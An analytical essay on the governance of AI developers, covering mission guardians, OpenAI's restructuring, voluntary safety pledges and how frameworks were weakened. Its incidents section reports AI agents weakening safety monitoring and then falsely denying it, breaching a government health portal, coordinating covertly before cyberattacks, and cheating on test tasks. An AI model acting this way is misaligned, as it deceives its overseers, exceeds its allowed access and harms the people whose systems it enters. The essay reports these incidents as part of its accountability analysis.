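The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, agree that directors may do too little for a mission, but argue that they may also do too much. They write about "guardians", who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Investors cannot dismiss them, and guardians are not paid more for pursuing the mission well.

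The paper's main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their differences in private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they wanted to end sales in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and several lawsuits followed.

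A year later Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories. Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the directors had cost their owner money and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

The size of the loss is less clear than the paper suggests. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but the company published disappointing results that same month. Its chief executive resigned in 2022, but a Reuters headline that the paper cites linked his departure to a failed deal with the drugmaker GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

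The guardians lost because Unilever controlled the company's operations and finances, so it could give the licensee the Israeli business without their agreement. In late 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, and the new owner introduced a nine-year term limit that forced out the chair and two other directors. The rest resigned rather than sign the owner's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging these changes in court, but for now the owner has got rid of guardians it was not supposed to be able to remove.

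Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with those investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Foundations have controlled successful businesses for decades, but under easier conditions. Patagonia and Bosch have no outside investors. The drugmaker Novo Nordisk does, but its foundation's mission fits well with making money. An AI developer that wants to withhold a profitable model while raising billions of dollars has outside investors whose interests conflict with its mission.

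### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, who was both chief executive and a fellow director. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

OpenAI's directors had all the legal power they needed to put its mission ahead of its investors. The nonprofit they ran controlled the business, they chose their own successors, and they owed investors no duty to make a profit. OpenAI had also warned each investor in writing that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

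The employees and Microsoft had more leverage. Microsoft promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI, and about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to accept, according to Fried and Reiter. Many of them had expected to sell some of their shares. According to the Harvard chapter, outside investors were pulling out of those sales and considering whether to value the company at zero. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

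This is close to what the theory of superstakeholders predicts. It does not prove that money motivated the staff, who may also have been loyal to Altman, angry that the board explained very little, or reluctant to be the only person who had not signed. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* goes further and describes OpenAI as having been a Microsoft "satellite" since Microsoft's first investment in 2019. That seems too strong, since Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Microsoft's power came from being able to hire the whole staff and supply them with computers the following week.

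It is less certain that the directors were defending safety. Stokel-Walker reports that the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI later hired to review the episode, concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not concern about AI safety. But Fried and Reiter think safety was apparently part of the reason, and a former director said the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". These accounts are compatible, because a board cannot supervise safety if it cannot rely on what its chief executive says. But OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached their conclusion.

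If the review is right, investors did not overturn a safety decision, but the crisis still matters for the hospital model. Directors who block a release need the staff to stay and the computers to keep running afterwards, and OpenAI's directors could not even keep a chief executive dismissed for a week.

Fried and Reiter count the crisis as a second case of double trouble because the investors nearly lost everything and OpenAI may have become less safe. Researchers known for their concern about safety, including its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, later left to start competing companies. The evidence of harm to investors is weak, since they avoided the loss. In February 2024, three months after the crisis, a sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. It is also hard to say whether AI became more dangerous because cautious researchers went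 to work elsewhere.

### From capped profit to ordinary shares

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit that would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It soon needed more money than donors would give. In 2019 it moved its staff into a for-profit subsidiary and took $1 billion from Microsoft. It also dropped the words about financial return from its mission statement.

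OpenAI capped what investors could earn and promised any surplus to the nonprofit in order to keep the mission first. A cap should weaken the pressure for profit once investors reach it, because they then gain nothing from another risky release. But for years the caps had little effect on what investors wanted, because they went as high as 100 times the investment. At that cap, someone who put in $10 million could keep profiting until they had received $1 billion.

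| Stage | Who controls the business | Limit on investors' returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2015: nonprofit | The nonprofit's directors | No investors |
| 2019: capped-profit subsidiary | The nonprofit's directors | Up to 100 times the investment |
| December 2024 plan, later dropped | The company's own board, with the nonprofit as a shareholder | None |
| October 2025: public benefit corporation | The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board | None |

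By late 2024, investors wanted ordinary shares and could insist on them. In March 2025, the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI, on terms that allowed the total to fall to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI's plan would have removed the caps on investors' returns and ended the nonprofit's control.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware prevented the second change. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The final terms also required directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests when deciding questions of safety. Aprill, the tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants. Fried and Reiter agree that OpenAI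 could not easily free itself of its guardians because it had begun as a regulated charity.

The investors therefore got rid of the caps but not the nonprofit's control. The foundation received 26% of the business in place of its claim on all profits above the caps. It would have done better under the old terms only if profits became enormous, the situation the caps were meant for. The foundation kept control because two public officials could have gone to court.

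In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract appears on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI's new structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for businesses that want to add a public purpose, but OpenAI used it to make room for profit in an organisation that already had one. The duty to balance interests, which requires directors of an ordinary business to consider the public, instead required OpenAI's directors to consider the investors.

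Elon Musk went to court to try to hold OpenAI to its original purpose. He had helped found and fund the nonprofit, and by 2024 he owned a competitor. He accused Sam Altman and OpenAI of betraying the mission by working with Microsoft to make money from OpenAI's technology. He dropped his first suit in June 2024 and filed a similar one in August. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

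A private plaintiff has to prove that the defendant violated the plaintiff's own legal rights, so the verdict does not establish that OpenAI kept to its mission. Normally only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce its purpose, so the attorneys general are the most likely to bring another case. But the suit gave the public some information, including Kolter's testimony about the safety committee.

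### Comparing Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The broadest study of the question is *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, which is often critical of the industry. Maroussia Lévesque, who teaches law at Queen's University in Canada, compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies have done. All three say they want to benefit humanity. Google is the only ordinary corporation among them, and OpenAI has had three legal forms, so she can compare structures over time as well as between companies.

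Lévesque finds that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any conflict in favour of their financial interests. The main reason she gives is the cost of training and running AI systems, which forces every developer to keep raising money. Her finding suggests that legal form does not matter a great deal. If it did, Google should have put profit first more often than the other two, and OpenAI's conduct should have changed with its structure.

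In July, a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, noticed a similar pattern. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the panel's judgment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. With Meta, an ordinary corporation controlled by one man, the four companies include almost every kind of corporate structure in the industry.

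Three or four companies are too few to show that legal form has no effect. They all compete for the same customers and engineers, and that competition may hide modest differences in the effects of their structures. Fried and Reiter expect guardians at one or two companies to do little for society while rival companies have none. Comparing companies' public conduct also tends to miss successful restraint. If OpenAI's safety committee had quietly delayed a model for two months, an outside researcher would probably have seen nothing unusual about the release date.

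The study is still good evidence against the stronger claim that a benefit charter or a trust is enough to keep a company to its mission. In 2025, OpenAI changed its rules to get investors' money, so the investors did not need to break any.

### Delays that developers chose

Lévesque finds that the companies resolve "any" conflict in favour of money. That finding would be too strong if even one of them had accepted a real loss for safety. Amodei says Anthropic has done so "at many points", giving up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. Three delays in 2026 make it possible to examine such claims.

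The best-known case is Anthropic's decision in April to limit its Mythos model to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Outsiders could verify the restriction, because customers who wanted the model could not buy it. The cost is harder to establish. Anthropic lost whatever those customers would have paid, but a company short of computing power gives up less by withholding an expensive model, because it can use the same chips to sell a cheaper one. Potential customers also learned from the announcement how capable the model was.

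For part of the time before Anthropic widened access in July, the decision to limit access was not entirely its own. *Fable and Mythos are back* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US government had put export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and lifted them around the start of July. Only the weeks before the controls are clear evidence that Anthropic held back voluntarily, but they are still the best evidence that a developer will keep a finished product off the market when no law requires it to.

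Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run this autumn probably cost money as well. According to a company filing that Lévesque cites, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $5.1 billion every six weeks. Its existing models stayed on sale during the delay, so it kept most of that income. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, six weeks without it would cost about $500 million, and more if customers moved to a rival and did not come back.

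Nobody outside the company could have seen this delay, because outsiders cannot tell whether a training run has started. The public knows about it because Amodei disclosed it. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who should be able to confirm or contradict such a claim if their contracts let them speak.

OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model on 28 September. Customers could see the pause, but not how serious the problem was. OpenAI's claim that the pause was costly is plausible, but the company also had commercial reasons for caution that month. Its agents had already attacked other organisations' systems, and the European Commission had just raised the possibility of recalling models, so another incident could have cost OpenAI more than a late launch.

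An ordinary company can make decisions like these too. Google announced its LaMDA chatbot in May 2021 but still had not released it to the general public when ChatGPT appeared eighteen months later, partly because the company feared for its reputation. Google lost its lead in chatbots as a result. Its directors owed their duties to stockholders throughout, and the business judgment rule gave them wide discretion to wait.

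The three delays of 2026 are evidence that some executives will accept a loss for safety. They provide much less evidence about whether guardians can restrain an executive who will not accept one, because Amodei and Altman both defended the delays in public. Guardians and a chief executive have openly fought for control of a frontier developer only once, in November 2023, and the chief executive won.

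### What Anthropic's stock market listing changes

In the Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Experts told the agency that Anthropic's structure gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Google's 2004 prospectus included the motto "Don't Be Evil", which was not legally binding.

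The listing does not expose Anthropic to the takeover that Hart and Zingales describe, because a bidder could buy every share held by the public and still not outvote the founders. Twitter lacked this protection in 2022, when its board accepted Musk's $44 billion offer and then sued to make him complete the purchase. Anthropic's directors therefore have less reason than Twitter's did to fear losing their jobs if the share price falls.

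The pressure is more likely to come from the staff. Suppose Anthropic were worth $2 trillion and its shares fell by 5% on the day it announced another delay. Owners would lose $100 billion on paper, and an engineer with $2 million of stock would lose $100,000. When the company was private, nobody could see so quickly how much a delay had lowered the value of their shares. But employees who can sell their shares on the market do not have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, as OpenAI's staff were doing in 2023. Some may sell, put the money elsewhere and find it easier to argue for caution.

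Anthropic still needs capital. Its operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of the year was small next to its revenue, but it also has to pay for new computing infrastructure. If it sells more shares, their price will determine how much of the company it must give up to raise a given sum.

Lévesque expects AI companies to have even less incentive to put mission above profit as they go public, but also sees new opportunities for shareholder activists and people who want to use securities law. A listed company must publish regular accounts and disclose important risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them and the shares fall when the truth comes out. A promise to benefit humanity is probably too vague to support such a suit, but investors would have a much stronger case if Anthropic falsely said it had tested a model for its ability to attack hospitals. The damages would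 go to shareholders, but a hospital that had been attacked could learn from the case what the company had known.

The listing also makes it easier to sue over the balancing duty, because a plaintiff now needs $2 million of stock rather than 2% of Anthropic's shares. But the safe harbour that defeated MPower's stockholders still applies.

Investors' power over Anthropic's trust appears to have weakened. In May, Fried and Reiter described a "kill switch" that let a large majority of stockholders end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen. They thought this made a disaster like the one at Ben & Jerry's much less likely, but also made the trustees more likely to do too little. If Mowshowitz reads the prospectus correctly, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Outside investors who wanted to remove a cautious trustee would have to persuade the founders first.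 The trustees therefore have more to fear from the people who run the company and hold much of its stock than from outside investors.

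## Whether developers keep their voluntary commitments

Besides their broad promises to benefit humanity, developers have made more specific ones to governments and in their own safety frameworks. Outsiders can check some of these. Developers' record of keeping such promises matters for the White House accord because five of the six companies that signed it had made similar promises to the previous administration.

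### Scores on the 2023 White House pledges

In July 2023, seven companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Nvidia and seven others joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated media, report what their models could and could not do, study harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

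In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

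The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Nvidia scored 50%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the researchers' cut-off date.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This gap is worrying because someone who stole the weights of a model that might help shut down a hospital network could run it without the developer's safeguards. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding people who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

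A company can score zero without having broken a pledge. Only one of the eight pledges required companies to publish anything, and there are good reasons to keep security arrangements private. A company scores zero if it guards its model weights closely but discloses nothing, and it gets full marks for publishing an impressive policy even if it ignores that policy.

Some of the high scores are also too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated media partly because those that make no audio or images passed automatically. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had to do that to sell the models. Wang and colleagues cannot tell how much the pledges changed what companies did, and they blame the White House for not creating a way to monitor compliance.

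### Who published a safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. The companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep it below them.

Twelve companies had published a framework by March 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that the other eight still had not done so in November, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai). In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged both to publish a full framework. These companies plainly broke their promise, since it had a deadline and anyone could check whether they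 met it.

The leading American developers did publish frameworks, but a framework's usefulness depends on what it commits the company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

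This is a severe standard for a young industry, and the authors accept that low scores may be natural. Their comments on wording are more damaging. Many frameworks say that the company will act "as appropriate", or that it "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, a commitment it would keep even if it never considered pausing.

The AI Safety Index covers conduct as well as documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and companies' answers to a survey. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, the top scores were 2.66 (a C+) for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

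The index is a poor guide to whether companies keep their promises, because the panel graded them against its own idea of good practice, and a company could keep every promise and still fail. The panellists also chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and at least one, Sneha Revanur, runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. But the index does identify promises that companies have withdrawn. Besides weakening their pledges to pause, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all dropped earlier bans on military uses of their models.

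### How the frameworks changed

Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks line by line in *Silent Revision*, the most detailed record of these changes. The table shows some of the main revisions since the start of 2025.

| Revision | Earlier promise | What replaced it | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing | A clause that leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion | None; its list of 12 changes omits this one |
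| xAI, August 2025 | Have outsiders test its safeguards | Testing, without a promise that outsiders will do it | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Set a danger threshold at AI that speeds up AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate | The same threshold, without a number or dates | Said it had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's security | Delay development only while it has a significant lead | Promises by one company are unrealistic; the whole industry must act |
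| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | To match its regulatory obligations |
| Meta, 2026 | Do not release a model with "high" risk | Release it if safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate" | Listed the change in its changelog |
| xAI, June 2026 | Deploy a system only if it is dishonest less than half the time on a standard test | A general judgement about acceptable risk | None |

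Some of these changes matter less than they seem. Under Meta's old framework, staff were already supposed to bring a high-risk model down to moderate risk, so the new wording may change few decisions. Microsoft's change is also small, but it is awkward for supporters of regulation because the company relaxed a stricter voluntary promise to match the EU's code of practice, which requires a review at least once a year.

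The changes that refer to competitors are more serious. Anthropic now promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, and Google DeepMind may consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of models competitors already offer. Each clause is reasonable alone, because the public is little safer when one developer withholds a model that another is selling. But if all the careful developers make their caution depend on their rivals, one reckless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules.

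Zhu found that 230 of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, or 75%, became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If all of those count as improvements, improvements slightly outnumber losses. But the counts don't show whether the frameworks got better, because adding a promise to publish a report does not make up for losing a promise to stop.

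In their announcements and changelogs, companies also failed to clearly identify 64% of the changes, and for 30% they did not mention even the general subject. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. If a vague mention of the subject is enough, the two rates are almost the same. So companies usually mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment, but were less likely to say plainly that they had weakened it.

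California has required developers to justify material changes to their frameworks since January 2026, but the requirement does not seem to have helped yet. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of the changes in three revisions before that date and 67% in five revisions after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law by.

All these figures are estimates. Zhu worked alone and used Anthropic's Claude models to help classify the changes, including changes to Anthropic's own policy. Repeated runs usually gave the same answer on whether a commitment had become weaker, but were less consistent on whether an announcement was specific enough to count. The quotations in the table are easier to trust because anyone can compare the two texts.

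### Broken promises and amended ones

Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing any model that would let a person of modest skill shut down a hospital network. If tests show that a model would allow this and the company releases it anyway, the company has broken its promise. If it deletes the rule and announces the change before releasing the model, it has openly amended the promise. The danger to hospitals is the same either way, but the announcement gives customers, employees and legislators a chance to object. A company that deletes the rule and describes the new framework only as an improvement denies them that chance without technically breaking its word.

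Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy is the most disputed example. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy tied each level of capability to the precautions it would require, and committed the company to pause if its precautions could not keep pace. The new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), relies more on disclosure, and provides for regular risk reports, outside review of them and a public plan for improving safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

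Anthropic announced this at length and gave its reasons, so on the written record it amended the promise openly. It had revised the policy several times before, so nobody could reasonably have taken the text as permanent. But some people had relied on more than the text. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Anyone who took a job or defended the company in public because of such assurances can fairly complain that Anthropic broke its word. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely see it that way.

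Anthropic was not completely open about the revision either. Its explanation ran to more than 14,000 words but, by Zhu's count, omitted 27 of the 86 material changes. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. An earlier change had attracted much less attention. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause or delay whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. In October 2024 the company replaced that sentence with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's account of that revision.

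Companies made the Seoul commitments jointly and to governments, which makes amendment harder to defend. A developer's new plan to stop only if it is ahead of its rivals is hard to reconcile with a pledge not to deploy a model "at all" when the risk is intolerable. However, the signatories set their own thresholds, so a company could argue that it has only changed its view of which risks are intolerable.

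Outsiders rarely have the evidence to show that a developer broke its safety framework while the framework was in force. They would need the test results and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that independent reviewers examine such records and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commission reviews. Without such reviews, the lack of proven violations is weak evidence that companies comply.

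Companies also sometimes do more than they have promised. Anthropic's six-week delay this autumn came months after it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. But without that promise, the public now depends more on the judgement of the company's leaders.

### What happened in the chemical industry

To find out whether a voluntary programme changes what companies do, researchers need to compare its members with similar companies that did not join. Nobody has done this for frontier AI, where almost every leading developer has signed some voluntary commitment. The best-known comparison comes from the American chemical industry.

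In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation. Five years later the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices covering pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. Members had to adopt the practices, but they chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association never expelled a company for failing to comply.

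*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compares the 130 to 160 firms in the programme with the many that stayed out. It covers about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The law required these plants to report how much they released of more than 200 toxic chemicals. The study weights each chemical by its toxicity and compares each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

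Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, a check that depended on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not make its members clean up faster.

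Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by almost half over the same period. An observer without a comparison group could easily have credited Responsible Care with the drop. Studies of AI companies' pledges are open to the same mistake. OpenAI may have scored 83% because it took its promises to the White House seriously, or because it was already doing most of what they required.

King and Lenox suspected that some chemical companies joined their industry's self-regulation program for protection. Membership made a dirty company look much like a clean one, and nobody punished it for doing little. Frontier AI has only a few companies, and journalists and researchers watch all of them, so a company that does little will find it harder to hide. But chemical plants had to publish their emissions, while no law requires AI developers to publish how often their models misbehave.

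The industry eventually responded to such criticism by introducing outside verification and a system for disciplining members, as Andrew King describes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* from the Tuck School of Business. King thought the changes had helped, and cited later research in which members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that compulsory certification from 2005 had no detectable effect on emissions. The study compared members with non-members across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. A likely reason is that the original codes prescribed procedures but set no limits on pollution, so a plant could pass an inspection of its management and still pollute as much as before. The auditors in the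 Gujarat experiment, by contrast, measured the pollution itself. The White House accord's audits of a company's own controls sound closer to Responsible Care's certification.

### The incidents of 2026

This year's failures also show what companies tell people after something has gone wrong. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's October article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later, ABC News reported, the company described two more recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. METR reported the same month that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents had gaps, and OpenAI has since extended the monitoring.

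The most troubling delay concerned Australia. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

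How badly this reflects on OpenAI depends on when its staff found out. If they knew in June, they let three months pass without telling a government that an outside system had entered its health records portal. If they found out only in September, they had been running an agent they could not properly monitor. In either case, it is hard to say that OpenAI broke a voluntary commitment, because its 2023 pledge to share information about risks with governments set no deadline.

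Anthropic itself disclosed the false homicide tip and the visa applications. Officials can't easily tell when an AI model has sent a false tip or a bogus form, so they might never have traced either one to Anthropic without the company's help.

These cases give defenders of self-governance a good argument. Most of what the public knows about rogue agents comes from the companies that built them. Anthropic and OpenAI described failures that embarrassed them while trying to raise money from investors. Boeing, which worked under a powerful regulator, concealed a dangerous change to its software. If critics treat every admission as proof that companies cannot govern themselves, the companies will admit less.

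The argument is strongest for incidents that nobody else was likely to discover, such as the false tip. It is weaker when a victim needed to know quickly. If an agent had entered a hospital's network, the hospital would want to hear about it that day so that its staff could look for damage and change the passwords. A company that published a careful account three months later would be honest with the public but would do little to help the hospital.

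First accounts can also leave out important facts. In August, weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that further details had emerged, including that the agents had been communicating and working together. By then, members of Congress were demanding urgent action to understand what had happened. Officials relying on the first account would have prepared for a simpler problem than the one OpenAI had.

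Not all of the disclosures were purely voluntary, either. OpenAI's count reached 19 about a week after the White House task force demanded that developers report incidents. OpenAI may have planned to publish those cases anyway, but the accounts that it and Anthropic gave in the summer are better evidence of what companies do when they are free to stay silent.

The number of published incidents is a bad measure of safety. Suppose two developers each have 40 serious incidents in a year. One monitors its agents closely, finds 30 incidents and publishes 19. The other barely looks, finds five and publishes them all. The second company seems almost four times as safe and has been candid, but it missed 35 incidents. If the public punishes the company that publishes more, other developers will have a reason to look less carefully.

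Tests by outsiders avoid this problem because they do not depend on what a developer notices or admits. In early December the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
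| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI has a long list of published incidents, but its model GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least. This may partly reflect improvement, since most of the 19 cases date from May or June and the model is newer. Cheating on a test task is also much less serious than breaking into a health records portal, and a model that rarely does the first might still do the second. Google's two results show that knowing which company built a model is not enough to predict how it will behave.

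xAI and OpenAI both signed the White House accord, but xAI's model cheated more than 60 times as often as OpenAI's. King and Lenox warned that a shared code can be a "smoke screen" that hides the differences between its members. The signatures would not help a customer choose between these two models.

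## Whether governments can be trusted with the power

Many people who distrust developers' promises want a government agency to have power over model releases, but governments can abuse power or use it badly. Companies might shape the agency's rules to suit themselves, and a president might use the agency against critics. Its staff might not understand the models, and its delays might cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

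### Capture by the companies

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the best-known account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Each company in an industry can gain a lot from a favourable rule, so it pays for lobbyists and campaign contributions. Millions of consumers share the cost, and few lose enough to organise against it. Industries often want protection from newcomers. Stigler pointed out that the federal board that licensed airlines had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

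A power to approve AI models could have the same effect. In 2023 Microsoft proposed a new body that would license both the deployment of advanced models and the data centres that train them, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. An established developer could easily staff a licensing department, but a newcomer would need one before it had anything to sell.

David Sacks charges that Amodei's November plan is regulatory capture, on the basis that compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. If complying with an AI law cost every company $20 million a year, it would take 0.05% of revenue from a developer that brings in $40 billion, 4% from one that brings in $500 million, and all the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million.

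A revenue threshold like the one in the three state laws would spare the start-up most of this cost. But in a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, Sacks also objects that the rules do not suit the "long tail of small custom models proliferating in the enterprise". A revenue threshold only partly addresses this objection, because a bank that adapts a downloaded model for its own use may have billions in revenue. Lawmakers would have to count only AI revenue, or exempt companies that merely customise someone else's model.

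Exemptions are also risky, because an exempt company could build a model that helps someone shut down a hospital network. Lawmakers who want to keep the market open have to accept some of that risk or cover small companies only when a test shows that their models are dangerous.

Some supporters of regulation also worry about capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in *The New Republic*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

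AI companies spend money on politics. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. More money went into the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

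The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, as well as investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it spent none of the money on elections.

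The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

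The money may still have had influence despite these defeats. By Sledge's count, a week before the election, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where a donation is unlikely to change who wins but may earn the goodwill of someone who will vote on AI bills.

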